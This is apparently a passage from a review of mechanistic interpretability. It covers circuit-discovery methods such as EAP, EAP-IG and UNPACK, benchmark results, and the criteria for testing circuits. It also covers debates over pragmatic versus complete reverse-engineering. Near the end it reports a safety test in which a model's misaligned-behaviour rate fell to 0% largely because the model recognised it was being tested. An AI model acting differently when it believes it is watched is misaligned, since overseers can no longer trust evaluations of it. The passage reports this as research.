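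EAP agreed with hand-traced circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its scores were poor estimates of the exact patching effects. In the docstring model, they explained only 27% of the variation in those effects ($R^2 = 0.27$). Syed and colleagues acknowledge that hand-traced circuits are imperfect, so agreement with them is a noisy test. They got better docstring results by using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

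### When the gradient is flat

Gradients can miss a head whose effect passes through a nearly saturated softmax, as the previous-token head's does in the induction circuit. Suppose a copying head attends only to "Mary" and one "John", with a score $g$ points higher for "Mary", and the logit difference is four times the difference in attention weights, or $4\tanh(g/2)$. An earlier head supplies the whole score gap $g$, which is 8 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.

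| Method | Average gradient used | Estimated change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Actual patching | – | −4.00 |
| EAP | 0.0027 | −0.02 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.30 | −2.40 |
| Integrated gradients, many steps | 0.50 | −4.00 |

The answer depends entirely on this edge, yet EAP scores it near zero because the softmax is saturated at $g = 8$. EAP can also overestimate an edge's effect, as it did for several edges in the docstring model. Their effects levelled off as the replacement proceeded, which the initial gradient did not capture.

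Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, reduce this problem with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the two prompts and averages the gradient over $m$ points between them. If $e$ and $e'$ are the original and counterfactual embeddings, the score is

$$(z_u' - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

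They use five steps. The table assumes that the gap grows evenly as the prompts blend. In a real model, blending also changes every other component, so even many steps may not give the exact effect of patching one edge.

EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as its metric, which EAP cannot. EAP takes its gradient on the original run, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero and EAP would score every edge at zero.

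Hanna and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured each circuit's faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance remains when every edge outside the circuit is given its counterfactual value. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges preserved none of the performance. EAP ranked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer too low, and little else works without that edge. EAP-IG ranked it highly. But on the name task, both methods levelled off at about 60% faithfulness when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 80%.

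EAP-IG's scores correlated more strongly than EAP's with exact patching effects, with correlations above 0.8 on every task. Its errors were similar in size, however, so its success doesn't come from consistently smaller errors. Its ranking of edges was more accurate mainly among the top 50 or so, which matter most for a small circuit. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the approximation.

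### Comparing the methods

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare discovery methods on the same models, tasks and counterfactual prompts. For a circuit $C$ in a full model $N$, they define faithfulness as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. They build circuits of many sizes with each method and plot $f$ against the fraction of edges kept. The circuit-model distance is the area between this curve and 1, so lower is better.

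| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Names, Llama-3.1 8B | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, perhaps because it runs so slowly that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. It also tests each edge alone, and those results may not predict what happens when many edges are missing.

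The small differences between the top scores are weak evidence about circuits small enough for a person to read. The area is measured over all circuit sizes up to the full model, and circuits with less than 1% of the edges cover only about 1% of that range. A method that recovered nothing with circuits below 2% of the edges, and everything with larger ones, would score about 0.015. In GPT-2 small, 2% is already 650 edges.

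A second measure, the area under the curve, is higher for circuits that perform the task well. For the name task in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 1.85, although the full model's faithfulness is 1. The circuits score higher than the full model because they leave out parts that lower the score, such as negative name movers. A high value therefore helps identify parts that improve performance, but it isn't evidence of a complete explanation.

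Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a circuit they had specified for the name task, so they could check edges against a known answer. EAP scored 0.73, EAP-IG 0.71 and exact patching 0.28, where 1 is perfect and random edges scored 0.44. This order differs from the one on ordinary models, but a single trained model doesn't settle which method is best.

Three teams submitted eight methods to a later competition on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining scores from several methods raised the second measure to 2.43 on the name task in GPT-2 small. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts, which brought the distance from the model down to 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, though, the same approach left a distance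 of 0.45, much worse than EAP-IG's 0.14.

### Passing credit back through one run

EAP and EAP-IG still need a counterfactual that matches the original prompt token by token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out. UNPACK, the method behind *Every Component Is a Lookup*, scores connections from a single run on one prompt, without gradients. It starts with the bars from direct logit attribution and passes them backwards as credit:

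1. Divide each head's credit among the positions it attends to, according to how much each contributed to the head's output.
2. Split each position's share into equal thirds for the query, key and value.
3. Divide each third among the earlier components that wrote what the head read, according to their contribution to the attention score or the value.
4. Repeat for those components until all the credit reaches the embeddings.

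For an MLP layer, the credit goes to its neurons and then to the components that activated them.

If a copying head has a bar of 3.0 and 2.7 of it comes from "Mary", UNPACK splits the 2.7 equally between the query, key and value, so each gets 0.9. An earlier head that supplied a third of the query's contribution would get 0.3 of credit, even if its own bar were zero. UNPACK can therefore find heads that a bar chart misses. But the equal split is an assumption, so comparing credit within one branch makes more sense than comparing it between branches.

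Another difficulty is that contributions of opposite sign can inflate credit. If two components contributed 10 and −9, dividing each by their sum would turn one unit of credit into 10 and −9 units. UNPACK limits this inflation. Without the limit, its ranking of input words was no better than chance.

On 100 sentences from the name task, UNPACK started from the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified and ranked the earlier heads that fed into them. It recovered all three connections for which they had named the branch:

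| Receiving heads | Branch | Sending heads | Median rank | Share of rankings that include them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | Query | S-inhibition | 1 | 100% |
| S-inhibition | Value | Duplicate-token | 1 | 95% |
| S-inhibition | Value | Induction | 2 | 96% |
| Induction | Key | Previous-token | 3 | 98% |

In the name movers' key branch, the S-inhibition heads ranked only tenth and appeared 48% of the time, so the method does distinguish between branches. But UNPACK started from known heads, so this tests whether it can find their inputs, not whether it could find the circuit without that starting point.

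The rankings also exclude layer 0, where heads receive high credit whether or not a name is repeated. Among the name movers' inputs, head 0.8 received 13.3% of the credit and S-inhibition head 8.6 only 1.5%. On control sentences with three different names, head 8.6's share fell to 0.6%, while head 0.8's was 13.6%. Among the S-inhibition heads' inputs, the share of duplicate-token head 3.0 fell further, from 4.4% to 0.2%. Layer-0 components seem to act like a constant contribution to every prompt.

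Part of the reason may be that UNPACK credits a write for raising an attention score even when it raises every position's score equally. ACC++ corrects for this. Comparing UNPACK's credit on the original prompt and on a control prompt also reveals the problem, but requires the matched prompt that UNPACK was meant to avoid.

### Do the same edges come back?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats an automatically discovered circuit as an estimate from a sample. An edge's exact effect varies from prompt to prompt, so its average depends on which prompts the researcher uses. EAP and EAP-IG add approximation errors. Choosing a cut-off can then magnify small differences, because edges with nearly equal scores may fall on opposite sides of it.

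Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts 100 times and also varied the wording, the counterfactuals, and the averaging and scoring methods. They tested three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges that appear in at least one of the circuits. Two 100-edge circuits that share 80 edges, for example, have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. The researchers found substantial instability at every stage, and no method consistently gave similar circuits when several settings changed at once.

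The graphs are not arbitrary, however. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied choices that published implementations use and found an instability score of 0.27 for discovered circuits, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. This comparison covered only one model and one task.

Other researchers have found much more stable circuits. Punzo and colleagues ran EAP-IG on three samples of their animacy prompts, and the circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 in each of four models. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, also describe circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable when they resample the data.

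These findings may be compatible. Punzo and colleagues used 500 prompts per sample, all from one sentence template, and kept only those on which the model clearly succeeded. Their circuits also contained up to 13% of the edges in some models. Larger samples of similar prompts should give steadier averages. A circuit that is stable under resampling may still change when the wording or the method changes, which is much of what Méloux and colleagues tested. Reporting how often each edge reappears would be more informative than reporting one graph. Even a stable graph could be one of several that fit equally well, a problem called non-identifiability.

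### From a list of edges to an explanation

Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs describe their company's toolkit, CircuitKIT, which offers thirteen discovery algorithms. They have tested six of these on several families of models. The toolkit also runs six kinds of check on a circuit, including whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour and whether it survives changes in the data. By their own count, none of the six other libraries they compare supports more than two of these checks. They recommend using several checks because the choice of replacement values can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

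CircuitKIT saves each result as a record of the task, the model, the settings and a score for every component, but it doesn't record what each component does. ACDC, EAP and UNPACK don't provide that information either. Conmy and colleagues automate the patching experiments but leave researchers to explain each part.

A scored list of edges is a ranking of connections, which is more informative than a ranking of heads. In models A and B, which had identical bar charts, an edge from the tally head to the copying head's query would matter only in model A. But the edge would look the same whether it carried the repeated name or that name's position. Wang and colleagues had to swap names and positions separately to tell these apart. ACDC also found the docstring circuit's head 1.4, but its graph combined all token positions, so it couldn't show that the head does two jobs.

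Some researchers now give this step to AI agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system that receives a task, its prompts and a list of components already known to take part. For each component, an agent proposes a role, designs experiments to test it and revises the proposal. A language model then groups components with similar roles. The system does the interpretation that discovery algorithms leave undone, but it depends on their list of components being right.

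Checking an agent's answers is difficult because an agent that explains the name circuit correctly may have learned the explanation from Wang and colleagues' paper during training. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a test, AgenticInterpBench, built from small models whose circuits people specified in advance, so an agent's descriptions can be checked against those circuits. Such models are probably easier to explain than ones that learned from ordinary text, so a good score would not guarantee success on GPT-2.

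The same paper describes the roles of heads in a larger model, with evidence for each. At the final token, one head puts an average of 0.979 of its attention on an input called A, which gets the most attention in all 99 prompts. Zeroing the head's output there reduces accuracy from 100% to 19.2%. This is good evidence that the head attends to A and that the model's accuracy depends on the head's output, but weaker evidence that the head carries A's value. Activation patching from a prompt with a different A would test that directly.

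## What must be shown before a traced graph counts as an explanation?

A person or AI agent who traces a graph still has to show that the model works the way the graph and its labels suggest. Wang and colleagues proposed that a circuit should perform like the whole model (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for the task (completeness), and contain nothing irrelevant to the task (minimality).

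### Three criteria

Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model $M$. Let $F(C)$ be the average when the circuit $C$ runs alone, with averages in place of every other head's output. $M \setminus K$ and $C \setminus K$ are the model and the circuit after a set of heads $K$ has also been replaced. The criteria are then:

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- Completeness: $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$ inside $C$.
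- Minimality: for every head $v$ in $C$, there is some $K$ inside the rest of $C$ for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Wang and colleagues explain the last two with a model that has two identical subcircuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, joined by OR. Suppose the logit difference is 3 if at least one subcircuit works and 0 if neither does.

| Proposed circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Effect of its least important head |
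|---|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| $C_1$ and $C_2$ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| $C_1$, $C_2$ and an idle head | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three proposals are perfectly faithful, but the first has a flaw. If we remove $C_1$ from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has $C_2$ and scores 3.

The second proposal shows why minimality involves a set $K$. Removing one head of $C_1$ changes nothing while $C_2$ is intact, so the head looks useless. Once $C_2$ is gone, removing the same head lowers the score from 3 to 0. Removing the idle head in the third proposal changes nothing, no matter which other heads are missing.

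### How the name circuit scores

On its own, the 26-head circuit for choosing a name falls 0.46 short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it recovers 87%. Completeness is harder to test, because the circuit should still match the model when any subset of its heads is removed from both, and 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried removing random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found only small gaps between the circuit and the model. When they built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, the gaps reached up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference.

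The two results are compatible because faithfulness is the completeness test with nothing removed, which is only one of 67 million conditions. One of the greedily chosen sets contains two name movers (9.6 and 9.9), two induction heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a previous-token head (2.2). When the full model loses such a set, heads outside the circuit can respond, but in the isolated circuit those heads are fixed at their averages. A likely explanation for the large gaps is therefore that the model has other routes to the answer, as in the OR example. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate them, but in 2026 Gong and colleagues found helpful backup heads missing from the original list, which fits this explanation.

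How much a gap of 3.09 matters depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. The greedy search looks for the worst case, and a model missing five or six of its heads never occurs in normal use. By the completeness criterion, a head is part of the mechanism if the model would need it once some other heads were removed, so the backup heads belong to the circuit even though they do little in a normal run. Someone who wants to explain only the normal run could reasonably leave them out.

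Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers or the heads with more diffuse attention. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit, so it would be the better circuit if faithfulness were the only test. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was less complete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both.

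The minimality scores vary widely. Removing head 0.1 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 1.90 to 0.60 when the other two duplicate-token heads have also been removed. Removing backup head 9.0 lowers it only from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the name movers and negative heads are gone. Wang and colleagues count any effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference as nontrivial, a threshold that head 9.0 barely reaches. This test is lenient, especially since they could choose a different $K$ for each head.

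### Why the score depends on the test

The figure of 87% belongs to one way of isolating the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Three of them show the range:

| Choice | Name circuit | ACDC | Greater-than circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the graph | Heads | Heads and MLP layers | Heads and MLP layers |
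| What the test replaces | Whole heads | Single edges | Whole paths |
| Replacement | Average | Value from a counterfactual prompt | Value from a counterfactual prompt |
| Token positions | Specific ones | All | All |

The second row matters most for the name circuit because the central claims about that circuit concern connections, such as induction heads supplying values to S-inhibition heads. When the test replaces only heads outside the circuit, the 26 heads inside can still communicate through any connection, including those missing from the account. The 87% is therefore stronger evidence for the list of heads than for the connections between them. The evidence for the connections comes from path patching.

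The replacement value determines what the circuit has to do. If the value is an average over sentences with three names, the circuit only has to choose between names, whereas with zeros it would also have to predict that a name comes next.

Denoising a circuit means restoring its normal outputs in a run on a counterfactual prompt. Miller and colleagues point out that the restored outputs can then affect the answer through edges outside the circuit. Replacing everything outside the circuit blocks those edges, so the two methods are not equivalent.

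One study tested several published circuits and found that their faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to choices about what to replace and what to replace it with, even when those choices seemed insignificant. It concludes that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit. It doesn't recommend one correct method, because different replacements pose different tasks, and each task may have a different best circuit. A score is still informative if researchers report exactly what they replaced and with what.

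How a study combines scores across prompts can also change the result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 4. Both average 3, so the faithfulness gap is zero. But the circuit recovers 200% of the model's logit difference on the first prompt and 80% on the second, for an average of 140%. Neither summary shows that the circuit is off by 1 on each prompt.

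Scores above 100% also occur in practice. The original name circuit recovers 258% of the model's logit difference on the prompts from Nainani and colleagues in which the right name appears three times, so the 87% overstates how well the circuit explains the model's behaviour there.

### Could the result be chance?

A score also needs a baseline. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduced formal statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every part is needed. The comparisons include random circuits, since a large enough random circuit may also do fairly well.

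The tests were applied to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand met the ideal standards, while those found in trained models, including the name circuit, met them only to varying degrees. This suggests that the tests can recognise a true circuit and that the ones found in trained models are approximations.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader statistical argument. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analyses ran many tests without correcting for their number. Circuit studies also run many tests. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had a 1 in 20 chance of looking important by accident,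 about seven would.

Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which interpretability methods, including causal ones, gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no learned algorithm to find. Running the same method on a randomly initialised model is therefore a useful control.

They also recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives. For example, if all the test sentences use the same name order, a high faithfulness score cannot rule out that the model copies the first name, as model B does.

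### Testing the roles

These scores don't measure what each head does. If someone swapped the labels "duplicate-token head" and "S-inhibition head" in the table of 26 heads, the circuit would still score 87%. Claims about the heads' roles need other evidence, such as the experiments that reversed the position and token signals separately.

Some heads play a given role only on certain inputs. Wang and colleagues classed head 0.10 with the duplicate-token heads, but it didn't behave like one on repeated random tokens. In ordinary text, it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier copy. So "detects repeated names" describes the head better than "detects repeated tokens", and only testing it on inputs from outside the task could reveal this.

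Causal scrubbing tests a graph and its roles together. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues introduced it in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). It rests on the idea that if an explanation is right, one can swap activations that the explanation treats as equivalent without changing what the model does. The steps are:

1. For each part of the graph, write down which information in the text its output depends on.
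2. For each part, pick another text at random that has the same information, and take the part's output from there. For parts that the explanation calls irrelevant, pick any text.
3. Run the model with all these outputs inserted, and measure how much worse its predictions are.

According to the usual account of induction, in the sequence "A B C A", the previous-token head's output at B matters only because it records that the preceding token is A. If so, we can replace it with the head's output at T in "Q R A T", where the preceding token is also A. The induction head's key at B should still match its query at the final A, and the model should still predict B.

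Different parts need outputs from different texts, so each path through the model gets its own copy of the input, as in the formula by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their study because deep models have too many paths.

Chan and colleagues applied the method to induction heads in a two-layer attention-only model. The usual account preserved only part of the heads' benefit to the model's predictions. A fuller account, in which the induction heads also use the outputs of other first-layer heads, preserved much more. This agrees with the path-patching results from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

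One experiment on the name circuit works as a small causal scrubbing test. If the S-inhibition heads send the name movers only the position where the repeated name first appeared, their outputs should be interchangeable between a sentence with the names Mary, John, John and one with Anna, Peter, Peter. When Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs between such sentences, the model kept 69% of its logit difference. The rest requires the token signal, which carries the identity of the repeated name.

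A good score in causal scrubbing is impressive only if the explanation allowed many swaps. An explanation that treats no two texts as equivalent allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score without explaining anything.

### Can several explanations fit?

A circuit that passes every test might not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the field's criteria guarantee a unique explanation. They call this property identifiability, a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely.

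They studied networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another is to check for the first without the second, or the second without the first. An invented network could do both at once:

$$y = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B) - \max(A+B-1,\,0)}_{\text{at least one, but not both}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\max(A-B,\,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(B-A,\,0)}_{\text{one without the other}}$$

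Each half of the network outputs 0.5 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. If any output above 0.25 counts as a 1, each half alone reproduces all the network's answers, so the two are equally faithful. Neither is complete, because the network still works when either half is removed. A complete circuit would have to include both halves.

Even in a complete circuit, the same neurons can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is $A + B$, where each input is 0 or 1. If we count activations above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes OR. If we raise the cut-off to 1.5, it computes AND. An interpretation also has to fit what the neighbouring neurons do, which rules out many possibilities. Méloux and colleagues still found several valid interpretations of a single circuit, as well as many circuits that computed XOR without error.

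They also tried the opposite strategy, which starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that implement it. To test a match, they set a variable in the algorithm to its value on another input, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. Two algorithms for XOR both matched perfectly, each in several places in the network, so even a strict causal test can accept conflicting explanations.

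Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, which is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. If it predicts what the model will do and how to change it, it is still useful when a second explanation does the same. Those who want a unique explanation could use stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several different kinds of test.

Explanations can also differ without conflicting when they describe a system at different levels. As an alternative to circuits, *Understanding AI from the Inside* points to research from the 1990s that described recurrent neural networks as machines moving between a limited number of states. This answers only part of the objection, though, because Méloux and colleagues counted explanations as conflicting only if they were of the same kind and explained the same behaviour.

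XOR may also be an unusually weak test, because it has only four possible inputs and many explanations can fit them all. The name circuit has to work for a hundred names, many sentence templates and a range of interventions. But GPT-2 small also has far more possible circuits than a network with six hidden neurons, and nobody has shown which difference matters more. Some apparently different circuits may also be versions of one mechanism, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found for common and rare words.

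The objection weakens the claim "These 26 heads are the circuit for this task" much more than it weakens "Reversing the position signal makes GPT-2 small prefer John." The second claim describes the result of an experiment, which remains true whichever circuit one favors.

### What a circuit claim should include

The table lists what the tests suggest researchers should provide when they claim to have found a circuit. The last column gives a rough judgement of how far researchers agree on each requirement.

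| Requirement | The name circuit | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| State the behaviour and the range of prompts | Two-name sentences from 15 templates | Widely accepted, but the necessary range is disputed |
| Say what each part reads, what it writes and why it attends where it does | Done for most heads, but not for the S-inhibition heads' attention | Accepted as a goal, though automated methods usually supply only a graph |
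| Test the connections by intervening on them | Done with path patching, but not in the 87% score | Widely accepted, but the method is disputed |
| Check the roles on new inputs | Done with random tokens and repeated names | Accepted in principle, with no standard set of inputs |
| Report what remains unexplained | The missing 13%, the large completeness gaps and the MLP layers | Widely accepted, but the measure and the acceptable amount are disputed |
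| Match the model after any removal | Fails the greedy test | Disputed, because damage can activate unused routes |
| Rule out every other explanation | Not shown | Disputed, and perhaps impossible |

The first five requirements are hard but possible to meet. The name circuit partly meets most of them, so it is reasonable to call it a circuit and to call the account of it incomplete. A ranked list of heads, however accurate, meets none of the requirements about roles and connections.

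A more basic disagreement is about what a circuit is. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, a November 2026 essay, CarolusRenniusVitellius argues that the field lacks a clear account of what computation in a neural network consists of. On this view, the main problem is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, which researchers have been treating as a detail.

### How complete should an account be?

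Meeting these requirements takes a great deal of work even for one task in GPT-2 small, and some leading research groups have decided that seeking complete accounts is no longer the best use of their time. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a practical safety problem, tries the simplest method first, and measures progress on a concrete task. Conmy, who helped trace the name circuit, and McDougall, who studied copy suppression, co-wrote the post.

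The Google DeepMind team was disappointed with progress on the more ambitious work, including its own, and gives several reasons why a nearly complete account still seems far out of reach. Models appear to spread features over many neurons and layers, and the methods for separating these features leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models that are interpretable by design remain too expensive at the largest scale. Current systems also work through long chains of reasoning and use external tools, which means that much of what they do can't be traced in a single run.

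The team's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers at the company subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and it worked better than features from sparse autoencoders. They didn't need to know which heads detect a test or how those heads do it.

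This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful. It is weaker evidence against tracing circuits, because the task was to suppress a behaviour, not to explain how the model produces it. The team considers ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants it judged by its results on practical tasks. They don't claim that it is useless or should stop.

Anthropic, whose researchers had written the framework that most circuit research uses, announced a similar change a year later. Its interpretability team had long focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives priority to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less.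 Another is the need to investigate incidents of models behaving badly. These investigations often depend on knowing why a model acted as it did, so they may still need some causal tracing, though not a complete account of the model.

One argument for continuing full reverse-engineering is that it may be easier than it looked. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are already understandable, the first of DeepMind's difficulties largely disappears. He proposes studying neurons and circuits directly and using AI agents to run experiments at scale. He trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly understandable at every size. But he presents the idea as a working hypothesis, and understandable neurons would not by themselves explain attention or self-repair.

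Others object to the pragmatic approach on principle. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that choosing research for its expected impact steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. Another reader replies that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller, incremental steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that researchers who pursue both understanding and performance will end up favoring performance because it is easier to measure. Interpretability methods would then survive only if they outperformed less resource-intensive methods that ignore a model's internals, whether or not they explained anything.

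The two approaches overlap more than this suggests, because Google DeepMind accepts understanding as a goal if researchers test it with predictions that could prove wrong. One such test it mentions is using prompts designed to make a model fail. The prompts that repeat both names are a modest example from the name circuit.
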